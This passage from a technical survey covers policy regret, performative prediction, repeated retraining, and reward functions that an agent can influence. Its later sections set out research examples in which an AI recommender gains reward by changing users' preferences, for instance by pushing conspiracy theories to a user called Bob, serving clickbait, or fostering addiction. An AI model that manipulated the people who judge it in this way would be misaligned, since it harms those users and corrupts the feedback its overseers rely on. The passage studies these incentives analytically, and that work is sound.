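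Their proof uses a fast option linked to two slow ones, so that using the fast option also moves both slow ones along their curves. The slow options are not linked to each other. In a run of 120 steps, each slow option gives a reward of 2/3 per step until it has moved 60 steps along its curve, and then nothing. The fast option gives 1 per step, either forever or only for its first 60 steps along its curve. If it stops, an agent that used it from the start gets a total of 60, because both slow options are used up as well. Using the slow options one after the other would have given 80. If the fast option never stops, spending the first half of the run on the slow ones loses 20 of a possible 120. The agent cannot tell which case it is in until halfway, and by then, whatever it does, it has lost at least 10 in one of them.

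### Policy regret

Neither dynamic regret nor the older standard detects the running robot's mistake. Both compare the agent's reward with what another action would have earned in the environment as it was at that moment, wear included. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret as a replacement. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward at step t, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Measured against the best single action y, the two standards are

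Ordinary regret = max over y of Σₜ [ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

Policy regret = max over y of Σₜ [ rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

In ordinary regret, the comparison action replaces the agent's action one step at a time, while the environment still responds to the agent's real history. Arora and colleagues describe this as a situation that could never occur, in which the agent secretly plays another sequence and the environment reacts to the original one. Policy regret compares two histories that could both happen. If the environment does not react to the agent, the two measures are equal.

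The robot's results over 100 days show how far apart they can be.

| Behaviour | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 634 | 0 | 166 |
| Always walks | 800 | 200 | 0 |

The walking robot has an ordinary regret of 200 because it could have earned 2 more by running on each of the 100 days. An algorithm that reduces ordinary regret will therefore make the walking robot run. Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve low ordinary regret either by earning more or by making the alternatives look worse. The running robot makes the alternative look worse, because wear lowers the return from walking as well as the return from running.

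Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the two goals can be incompatible even if the environment remembers only a few recent actions. In some environments, every sequence of actions that does well by one measure falls short by the other, and the shortfall grows in proportion to time. They also show that the conflict disappears in repeated games between two players who both use ordinary low-regret algorithms, if each player's strategy changes little in response to the other's last few moves. That result may apply to a pricing agent whose competitors also learn, but it doesn't apply to motors, because they don't learn.

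Policy regret depends on which alternatives the agent is compared with. Always walking is the best single action for 100 days, but the best plan is to walk for 77 days and run for the last 23, which earns about 822. Running makes sense near the end because the wear it causes has few days left to reduce earnings. Against this plan, the running robot's policy regret is 188 and the walking robot's is 22. Genalti and colleagues compare against the best plan, whereas the theorems below mostly use the best single action. Even against this weaker standard, no general guarantee is possible.

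### Why no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret

A useful guarantee is that regret is sublinear: it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment that depends on the agent's whole history.

The proof uses only the agent's first action. Any algorithm picks some action y first with a probability p above zero. In an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every later step if the first action was y, and 1 otherwise, the agent's expected total reward over T steps is about pT lower than that of an agent that always plays some other action. If the agent chooses its first action from two equally likely options, the expected loss is about T/2. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions give the same reward after the first step.

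In Kosoy's trap, described earlier, one early action also causes a permanent loss. In Arora and colleagues' version, even full knowledge of the current rewards would not help, because from the second step on, the choice of action makes no difference. The theorem means that any guarantee must rest on an assumption about how the environment responds, even though real environments are not built to punish a particular algorithm's first move.

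An algorithm can also do badly in an environment that has no trap. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, chooses each option with a probability that it adjusts after every reward. Arora and colleagues consider an environment that calculates these probabilities and sets each option's loss equal to its probability. EXP3 moves towards choosing all options equally often and keeps losing at a constant rate, while an agent that stayed with any single option would lose less and less per step.

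### Holding each action for a block of steps

A guarantee becomes possible if the environment has a bounded memory, so that the reward at each step depends only on the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues' method works with any bandit algorithm that has an ordinary guarantee:

1. Divide the run into blocks of τ steps, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, ask the algorithm for an action and repeat it for the whole block.
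3. At the end, give the algorithm the average reward of the block as if it were the result of a single step.

A variant of the robot example shows why this helps. Suppose running reduces only the next day's return, by 40 percent, and the motors then recover fully. Running every day then returns 6 a day after the first day, and walking every day returns 8. An agent that compares single days still prefers running, because running returns 10 and walking 8 after a day of walking, and running returns 6 and walking 4.8 after a day of running. With ten-day blocks, running averages between 6.0 and 6.4 a day and walking between 7.68 and 8.0, depending on the block before. Walking now looks better because most of the loss from running falls within the same block.

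The original robot gets no such help because its damage is permanent. Both options start each block at the same worn level, and running has the higher average in any block shorter than 48 days. A 48-day block of running would reveal the problem, but it would also reduce all later returns by 38 percent.

Arora and colleagues bound the policy regret of the block method by

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the ordinary regret of the underlying algorithm over J steps. The first term appears because the algorithm makes only T/τ decisions, each of which counts for τ steps. The second covers the first m steps of every block, when the environment still remembers the previous block's action. From step m + 1 onwards, the rewards are exactly what they would have been if the agent had always played its current action. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end.

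For a typical bandit algorithm, R(J) is of order √J, so the first term is about √(Tτ). Longer blocks increase this term and reduce the second. If the designer does not know m, blocks of about T^(1/3) steps give a policy regret of order (m + 1)T^(2/3). For a million steps and a memory of ten, the blocks are 100 steps long and the bound is about 110,000, ignoring constants. If the designer knows m, setting the first two terms equal gives blocks of m^(2/3)T^(1/3), or about 460 steps, and lowers the bound to about 43,000. The corresponding bound in an environment that does not react to the agent is 1,000.

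A designer who knows m can also discard the first m rewards of each block. The averages then don't depend on actions from earlier blocks, so the underlying algorithm needs a guarantee only for environments that don't react. The method can handle some external drift as well. If the underlying algorithm can compete with sequences that change action a fixed number of times, so can its block version, at the same T^(2/3) rate up to a logarithmic factor.

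### Whether the slower rate is avoidable

In 2012 Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could avoid the rise from √T to T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that the rise is largely unavoidable, even in the mild case where the environment has a memory of one step and only adds 1 to the agent's loss each time the agent changes its action.

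The hard case has two actions whose losses rise and fall together in a random walk, with a constant gap of T^(−1/3) between them. While the agent stays with one action, it sees only the random walk and learns nothing about the gap. Telling the actions apart takes about T^(2/3) switches. When T is a million steps, the gap is 0.01, so the agent either switches about 10,000 times, at a loss of 1 each, or risks losing an extra 0.01 at every step, which also adds up to 10,000. The original proof allowed losses outside a fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) established the same rate for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors.

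Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also ask whether the agent would benefit from seeing what every action would have earned at each step. The table shows how fast regret grows in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

| How the environment responds to past actions | Agent sees only its own reward | Agent sees every action's reward |
|---|---|---|
| It does not respond | √T | √T |
| It charges for each switch | T^(2/3) | √T |
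| It remembers a fixed number of steps, at least two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| It remembers everything | T | T |

Seeing the reward for every action solves the problem of switching costs but not that of memory. A robot that has been running can see what reward walking would bring today, on worn motors, but not what it would bring if the robot had been walking all week.

The worst case depends on losses that move together over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can keep its regret very close to √T despite switching costs, because the number of switches it makes grows only as log log T.

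*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since established the exact rate for switching costs, which is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. The simple block method is therefore worse than the best possible by a factor that grows slowly with T. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random moments within a block and gives most weight to the rewards just before and after a switch. Fluctuations that affect both actions have little time to change between those steps, so the difference in reward mostly reflects the difference between the actions. The technique suits environments where switching has a cost but no after-effects. For the robot that recovers after a day, the previous action still distorts the reward at the first step after a switch, and a designer who knew this would discard that reward.

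### What the agent has to know

Given these results, a designer needs to find out how long an action's effects last and whether they can be undone. Arora and colleagues connect these questions by comparing bounded memory with an earlier condition for learning, which requires an environment where the agent can recover quickly from its mistakes.

The longer the effects of an action last, the fewer comparisons the agent can make. An agent that makes one decision an hour makes 8,760 in a year. With a memory of three hours, about as long as Lyft's market took to settle after a switch between algorithms, the formula above gives blocks of about 43 hours. The agent can then make some 200 choices in a year, and the bound, again ignoring constants, is 14 percent of the most it could lose. If drivers instead take a week to change their habits, the blocks last 26 days, so the agent makes only 14 choices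 a year and the bound rises to 54 percent. If the effects last for months, the agent has almost nothing to learn from within a year.

An agent may not be able to tell the duration from its ordinary records, or even that it is causing the change. Suppose a robot has always run, and its returns fall by 1 percent a day. The cause could be wear from running or rust in the motors, and to find out which, the robot has to stop running for a while. After ten days of walking, the return from walking would have fallen by almost 10 percent if the cause were rust, but stayed level if it were wear. If the cause is rust, the robot loses up to 20 in reward by walking when it should have been running.

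Such a test fails if the damage doesn't show in the returns, as in the earlier counterexample, where wear stays hidden until the motor breaks. It also comes too late if the first trial of an action does permanent harm. In these cases, knowledge of the damage has to come from outside the agent's own experience, for example from an engineer who inspects the motors or has seen other robots fail. A rough estimate can be enough. Over 100 days, always walking beats always running as long as each day of running takes more than about 0.47 percent off later returns. The true figure here is 1 percent, so an engineer who estimated anywhere from 0.5 to 2 percent would still make the right choice between the two.

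## Repeated retraining when the environment responds to the policy

Many companies train a policy, freeze it at deployment and retrain it on fresh data when its performance falls too far. If the policy has changed the data, the retrained policy will change them again. The robot's motors never recover, but a market may settle at a new level each time the policy changes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) asked in *Performative Prediction* whether retraining in such cases eventually stops changing the policy, and whether the final policy is good.

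Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when the bank acts on a model with parameters θ.

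### Stable and optimal policies

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. There are now two ways to define the best model:

Performatively optimal: θ minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ).

Performatively stable: θ* minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ*).

In the first definition, the data change with each candidate model, but in the second, all candidates are compared on the data that θ* produces. Retraining on data from a stable model therefore returns the same model.

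In an invented example, an agent chooses an effort x, such as the amount of promotion for a service, and earns mx − x²/2, where m is demand. Customers tire of promotion, so demand settles at m = 10 − cx, where c measures how strongly they respond. For any fixed demand, the agent earns the most by choosing x = m.

With c = 0.5, an agent that starts at x = 0 finds a demand of 10 and raises its effort to 10. Demand then falls to 5, so the next retraining sets effort to 5. The following efforts are 7.5 and 6.25, and the sequence settles near 6.67, where the agent earns 22.2. Substituting 10 − 0.5x for m turns the earnings into 10x − x², which is largest at x = 5, where the agent earns 25. The stable policy therefore has a policy regret of about 2.8 per round. An agent that keeps retraining cannot stay at x = 5, because demand there is 7.5 and it would raise its effort to match.

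The gap arises because the retrained agent takes demand as given. An extra unit of effort lowers demand by c, which reduces the agent's payoff by cx. The agent ignores this loss, so it exerts too much effort.

The two solutions sometimes coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that forecasts trip length. A long forecast keeps drivers away and so shortens the trip. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain would add 10, but each minute of forecast above 30 shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute. A forecast of 38 minutes on a rainy day is then exactly right, so it is stable and no forecast can have a smaller error. The effort agent differs because it benefits from high demand as well as from matching it.

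When outcomes are random, even a pure forecaster can reduce its error by influencing them. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, which is also the true chance. The optimal forecast is 83 percent, although the true chance is then only 77 percent. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. If the coin represents a person's behaviour, the optimal forecast raises a moral problem, discussed in a later section.

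### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under four conditions:

1. The loss is smooth. Small changes in the data or the parameters cause only small changes in its slope, by a factor of at most β.
2. The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, so there is one best model for any data, and moving away from it has a growing cost.
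3. The response is bounded. When the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
4. The response is weak enough that ε is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the effort example, the loss is minus the earnings, β and γ are both 1, and ε equals c, so the condition is c < 1. At c = 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to the stable model, which is 6.67.

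Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. At c = 1.2, the response is too strong. The stable effort is 4.55, but an agent that starts at 5 moves to 4, then 5.2, 3.76 and 5.49, with each swing 20 percent wider than the last. If effort and demand cannot fall below zero, the agent ends up alternating between efforts of 0 and 10, and each time it chooses 10, demand falls to zero and it loses 50.

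If the environment responds abruptly to the policy, there may be no stable policy. Suppose demand is 10 when effort is below 5 and zero otherwise. The best effort for a demand of 10 is 10, but that effort reduces demand to zero. The best effort is then zero, which brings demand back to 10.

Without strong convexity, even a very weak response can prevent convergence. For example, an agent might divide drivers between two equally good districts, with no cost for crowding them into one. Each district becomes slightly less profitable as more drivers go there. If one district earns a cent more, the retrained agent sends everyone to it. The other district then earns more, and the next retraining sends everyone back. The quadratic cost in the effort example prevents these swings. Smoothness matters for a similar reason, because without it a tiny change in the data can change the best policy greatly.

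These are worst-case results, and retraining may still converge when their conditions aren't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 loan applicants, who could change three of their ten recorded features to look less risky. In one method, they retrained the model by single gradient steps, which adjust it slightly instead of refitting it. This converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the tested settings met the condition proved at the time to guarantee convergence for that method. It diverged when they responded too strongly.

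### How far a stable policy can be from the optimum

If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ. The two are therefore close when the environment responds weakly, but the bound can be too loose to use. For the effort agent with c = 0.5 and efforts limited to 10, L is 10 and the bound is also 10, which is the whole range, while the actual distance is 1.67.

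In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that a stable model can be the worst available even when retraining converges to it. Their counterexample is the effort agent in a market where effort creates demand. If demand settles at m = 0.8x, the agent earns 0.3x² once the market has responded. At an effort of 10, it earns 30 and demand is 8, so retraining lowers effort to 8, then to 6.4 and 5.12, and earnings fall to 19.2, 12.3 and 7.9. Effort and earnings both converge to zero, as the theorem guarantees for any response below 1.

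When retraining stops changing a policy, this is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good. At an effort of 6.67 in the original market, the agent forecasts demand correctly and retraining changes nothing, but the agent cannot tell from its current data that an effort of 5 would earn more.

Miller and colleagues propose estimating the response, then optimizing against the estimate. In the first few rounds of the original example, an effort of 10 produced a demand of 5 and an effort of 5 produced a demand of 7.5. If the response is a straight line, these two results give m = 10 − 0.5x, which is enough to calculate the optimum. The same data were available in retraining, but each round used only the latest demand. The method also works at c = 1.2, where retraining fails, and gives an effort of 2.94 that earns 14.7. It needs more trials when the data are noisy, and the extrapolation may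 be wrong if the response is not a straight line.

An agent that doesn't know the shape of the response can still improve step by step if the loss is convex when it includes the policy's effect on the data. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, given a further condition on how intermediate models affect the data. Some responses are harmless at any strength, such as the falling demand in the effort example, where earnings have a single peak for every positive c.

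### When both rewards and transitions respond

In reinforcement learning, deploying a policy can change both the environment's transition probabilities and its rewards. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, write these as P_π and r_π when the deployed policy is π. Let V(π′, π) be the value of following π′ in the environment that π produces. A policy π is stable if no π′ makes V(π′, π) higher than V(π, π), and optimal if it maximizes V(π, π) over all policies.

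The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy takes *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*. With ε = 0.2, a policy that always takes *b* earns 0.5 per step and is stable. A policy that takes *a* with probability ¼ earns 0.525, because taking *a* raises the reward for *b*. However, the rewards are then 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, so a retrained agent stops taking *a* and its reward falls to 0.5.

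Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in d, so a small change in rewards can switch the best policy from one extreme to another, as with the two districts. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty, called a regularizer, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squares of d(s, a). The penalty is larger when the policy concentrates on a few state-action pairs, so the retrained policy shifts gradually when the environment changes.

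Changing transitions cause a difficulty that prediction does not have. When P changes, so does the set of occupancy measures that any policy can achieve, and the original convergence proof no longer applies. Mandal and colleagues work instead with the dual problem, an equivalent form of the optimization in which this set stays fixed. They prove that retraining converges if the penalty is large enough compared with the response:

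λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond, and γ is now the discount factor.

### What the penalty costs

The same kind of penalty can stabilize retraining for the effort agent at c = 1.2. If the agent subtracts λx²/2 from its earnings when choosing an effort x, its best effort is m/(1 + λ), and retraining converges when c is less than 1 + λ. The table gives the true earnings, before subtracting the penalty.

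| Penalty λ | Effort where retraining settles | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not settle | – |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 13.7 |
| 1.2 | 2.94 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 7.1 |

The best penalty equals c, because it then charges the agent exactly the cost cx that retraining leaves out. This exact match is specific to the example, and choosing the penalty requires knowing c. In the market where effort creates demand, any penalty on effort moves the agent further from the best level of effort. A very large penalty is harmful in both markets because the agent then hardly responds to demand.

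The theorem for reinforcement learning requires very large penalties. With 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and responses of only 0.001, the formula requires the penalty weight λ to exceed about 197,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 246,000 for every policy, so an agent with this objective would almost ignore its rewards. Mandal and colleagues also bound the reward lost against the optimal policy. In the same problem, ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than the total reward only if the responses are below about five in a billion. The researchers believe more careful analysis could improve their bounds.

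The simulations needed much less. In a small grid world, one agent chose the direction of a shared actor, and other agents could overrule it by majority. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents adjusted smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they switched sharply to whatever looked best. With a fixed, smooth response, retraining settled only if λ was large enough, and settled faster as λ grew.

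A deployed agent also has to learn the new environment from limited data, and its policy determines what those data cover. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy visits the situations that matter for the next policy. More data per round brought their agent closer to the stable policy.

### Environments that respond gradually

The theory so far assumes that the environment has fully responded by the time of the next retraining. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each round's environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. They assume that if a policy stays in place, the environment approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started. They compare three schemes:

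- Repeated retraining updates the policy in every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps each policy for k rounds and then uses only the data from the last of them.
- Mixed delayed retraining also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, with more from the later rounds.

According to their bounds, the two delayed schemes need fewer retrainings and, if the environment responds only weakly to the policy, a smaller penalty. They may still take more rounds in total. The mixed scheme needs less data per round when the environment changes slowly, because data from earlier rounds are still informative.

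In grid-world simulations with k = 3, the mixed scheme settled fastest. Rank and colleagues suggest this was because it used more data for each retraining. They measured progress by the distance from the average of each run's last ten occupancy measures, so the comparison shows how soon a scheme settles but gives little information about how much reward its policy receives.

Whether waiting longer between retrainings helps depends on how strongly and how quickly demand responds to effort. In one example, the effort agent starts with effort and demand both at 10, c is 0.5, and demand closes a tenth of the gap to its new level each round. Retraining every round brings effort to 7.32 after ten rounds, while waiting ten rounds and retraining once brings it to 6.74, much closer to the stable 6.67. Waiting is harmful when c is 1.2 and demand closes half the gap each round. Retraining every round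 then cuts the distance to the stable effort by nine tenths each time, while retraining every four rounds increases it by 6 percent each time. Retraining every round works better in this case because the agent corrects its effort before demand has fully reacted.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied how often to redeploy a model when each deployment shifts the data immediately but the learner receives only one example at a time. They compared deploying after every update with making many updates before each deployment. In their experiments, deploying after every update generally did better when the model's effect on the data was weak, and waiting did better when it was strong. When the effect is strong, deploying a model updated on a single noisy example can shift the data too much.

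### Searching for the optimal policy

In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) present what they describe as the first method to reach a performatively optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the required precision. Their method evaluates each candidate policy in the environment that the candidate itself produces, whereas retraining evaluates candidates in the environment that the current policy produced.

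For the effort agent at the stable point of 6.67, this means deploying efforts of 6.77 and 6.57 and letting demand settle each time. The first earns 21.88 and the second 22.55, so earnings fall by about 3.3 per extra unit of effort, and the agent should reduce its effort. A retrained agent compares both efforts at the same demand and finds no slope.

The full method repeats such pairs of trials in many random directions and averages the results to estimate the slope, so it doesn't need a formula for the environment's response. It then moves the policy part of the way towards the actions with the best estimated slope, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum.

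The guarantee requires that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that their rates of change do too. Every state must also receive some minimum share of visits under any policy. The objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large relative to how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. If transitions respond too strongly, no bonus is large enough. When the bonus is too small, the method may stop at a policy where the objective's slope is zero although a better policy exists. When it is large enough, the method finds the optimal policy for rewards plus the bonus, which may not earn the highest reward alone.

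Chen and Huang compared the new method with repeated retraining in one synthetic environment with 5 states and 4 actions. The reward for each action equalled the policy's probability of choosing it. Both methods started from a policy that chose all four actions equally often. This policy is stable, so retraining never changed it, while the new method found better policies.

The test illustrates the difference between the methods, but it does not test the theorem, because the theorem's condition does not hold here. At the starting policy all four actions are interchangeable, so the slope is zero in every direction. If the condition held, this policy would be optimal. But it earns 0.25 per step plus a randomness bonus of 0.69, or 0.94 in total, while a policy that always picks the same action earns 1 with no bonus. The new method therefore succeeded in a case its guarantee does not cover, starting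 from a policy that retraining could not change.

The number of trials is another obstacle to live use. The method ran 1,000 pairs of trials in each of 401 iterations, so it evaluated about 802,000 policies. A simulator can calculate their values directly. If a live market took about three hours to settle under each policy, as Lyft's did, testing them all on a single system would take some 275 years.

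### Small, smooth and repeatable responses

All these guarantees assume that the environment responds moderately and regularly. Whether the response is small depends on the agent's reach. A promotion seen by one customer in a thousand can hardly change total demand, but Lyft's matching system assigns the rides in all the company's markets. An engineer cannot determine ε from the records of a single policy, because ε describes how the data would change under another one.

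A smooth response is most plausible when it comes from a large crowd. Each driver may quit abruptly at some level of pay, but if those levels differ, the total number of drivers changes gradually. A single large actor can cause a jump. When New York set driver pay by a utilization formula, Uber and Lyft locked drivers out of their apps. A curve fitted to earlier, smaller adjustments would probably not have predicted the lockouts.

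Repeatability is the hardest condition to meet. Perdomo and colleagues state that the same model, deployed at two different times, must produce the same distribution of data. External drift breaks this condition and especially affects methods that rely on small differences. In the two trials near 6.67, a 1 percent rise in baseline demand during the higher-effort trial would hide almost all of the difference in earnings. Alternating the policies over many hours-long blocks, as Lyft did, averages out much of this drift. But blocks that short cannot capture a response that takes weeks, such as drivers changing their working habits.

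Rank and colleagues relax repeatability by letting the environment respond to a policy gradually, but under a fixed policy it must still settle into the same behavior whatever happened before. Motors that wear out violate this condition, and a ride market may too, because drivers who have sold their cars may not return when an old policy is restored.

Neural networks raise a separate problem because their losses are generally not strongly convex in the parameters. Mandal and colleagues prove their results for tables of states and actions, and warn that a stable policy might not exist with more general approximations. Rank and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Mofakhami and colleagues that guarantees convergence without strong convexity in the parameters, but it covers prediction, where the model does not also change the transitions between states.

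The experiments described here are all simulations in which the researchers specified how the environment responds to the policy. They show that retraining can settle, oscillate or stop at a poor policy, but not how often each happens in deployed systems. An operator can learn more about a particular system by holding a clearly different policy in place until the market settles. For example, if the agent at an effort of 6.67 were held at 4 instead, it would earn 24 rather than 22.2 once the market settled.

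## Rewards from people whom the agent can influence

When an agent's reward comes from people who click, rate or answer questions, its actions can change what those people count as a good result. Wear on a robot's motors doesn't do this, though it does change how much reward the robot can get. Repeated retraining went wrong because the agent ignored its own effect on the environment. But if the environment includes the people who judge the agent, taking that effect into account gives the agent a reason to change them.

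### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to this case. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are still the sets of states and actions. Θ is a set of cognitive states, and a cognitive state θ includes everything in a person that affects how they judge the agent, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same event can earn different rewards from the same person at different times. The transition function

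T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the person's next cognitive state. If θ′ depends on the action a, the agent can influence its judge.

People's preferences also change without any agent, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

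P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where H is the number of steps. In words, the person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would have developed without the agent. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for the objective influences the person in this sense. If even one of the best policies leaves the person's development as it would have been, there is no incentive.

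The definition applies whether or not the agent plans to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, this objective also creates an influence incentive.

### What an agent gains by changing Bob's mind

In the main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives the system a reward of −100 for showing them and 10 for doing nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 for being shown more and −100 for doing nothing. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

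| Number of steps | Total from always showing conspiracy theories | Total from always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time, so there is an influence incentive. A stronger initial objection from Bob would only make the required horizon longer. If his first reaction were −1,000, influencing him would be the best policy for horizons of 13 steps or more.

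These totals score each action by Bob's judgement at the time. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do the same, because their reward at each step is usually the user's engagement at that step, such as a click. If Bob's original judgement were used throughout, ten steps of conspiracy theories would score −1,000 instead of 800. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement they use, and the next section discusses them.

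Both policies are performatively stable for an agent that considers only the next reward. Doing nothing keeps Bob in his natural state, and showing him conspiracy theories keeps him a conspiracy theorist. In each state, the policy that keeps him there looks best. But the first policy earns 10 per step and the second earns 100 in the long run, so the performatively optimal policy is to change Bob. A method that improves on retraining by searching for the optimum would therefore make things worse for him.

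### How far ahead the agent plans

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which the agent adds up its reward. A longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible, because an agent that plans fewer than N steps ahead cannot learn a strategy that takes N steps. It can also leave time for the gains from influence to make up for the reward lost in exerting it, and it can include later harm from that influence in the total.

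One of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples shows all these effects. At the start, the agent chooses either to influence a person throughout the run or to do nothing throughout. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 in each of the first two steps, because the person's judgement changes only after the second. It then earns 9 in the third step and 1 less in each step after that.

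| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Too short to change the person's judgement |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Influence is possible but does not pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Later losses outweigh the gains |

In this example, the agent has an influence incentive only if its horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

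Influence becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon if its gains last. Carroll and colleagues prove this for problems without randomness in which a person has two cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. In these problems, a sufficiently long horizon creates an influence incentive if the best average reward per step is even slightly higher after the person leaves the first state than if they stay in it. Suppose a single act of influence yields a reward of −100 instead of 10, as with Bob, but each later step yields 11 instead of 10. Influence then gives a higher total reward over 112 or more steps.

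A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, as Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows. Clickbait brings a higher reward than ordinary news at first, but it lowers later rewards because the user stops trusting the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives a reward of 6 for news and 10 for clickbait, while a user who has lost trust gives 1 for anything from then on. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses news, because news followed by clickbait gives 16, while clickbait followed by anything gives 11. If it replans at every step, it never serves the clickbait. If it plans once for a run with a known end, it serves clickbait at the last step, much as the robot with 100 days to work does best by running for the last 23.

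Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Using a hypothetical recommender, they warn that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait could also be long enough for the system to learn how to make users addicted. It is an open empirical question whether recommenders in use have learned such strategies.

### When the training method reveals an incentive

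A designer worried about slow, harmful influence might set the discount factor to zero so that the agent considers only its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an agent trained this way can still act as if it were planning ahead.

They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender that predicts what users will click can become more accurate by making better predictions, but also by changing users' interests or driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Similarly, the forecaster in the coin example exaggerated its forecast to make the coin more predictable. If it were forecasting people instead, it would be changing their behaviour to improve its own accuracy, which is the moral problem with the optimal forecast.

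Krueger and colleagues distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether it affects what a learner does. An incentive for some behaviour exists if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour at above-chance levels. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner.

Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and the reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

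| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives up some reward now to reach a state that yields more later, as does showing Bob the first conspiracy theory. An agent meant to consider only its immediate reward should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

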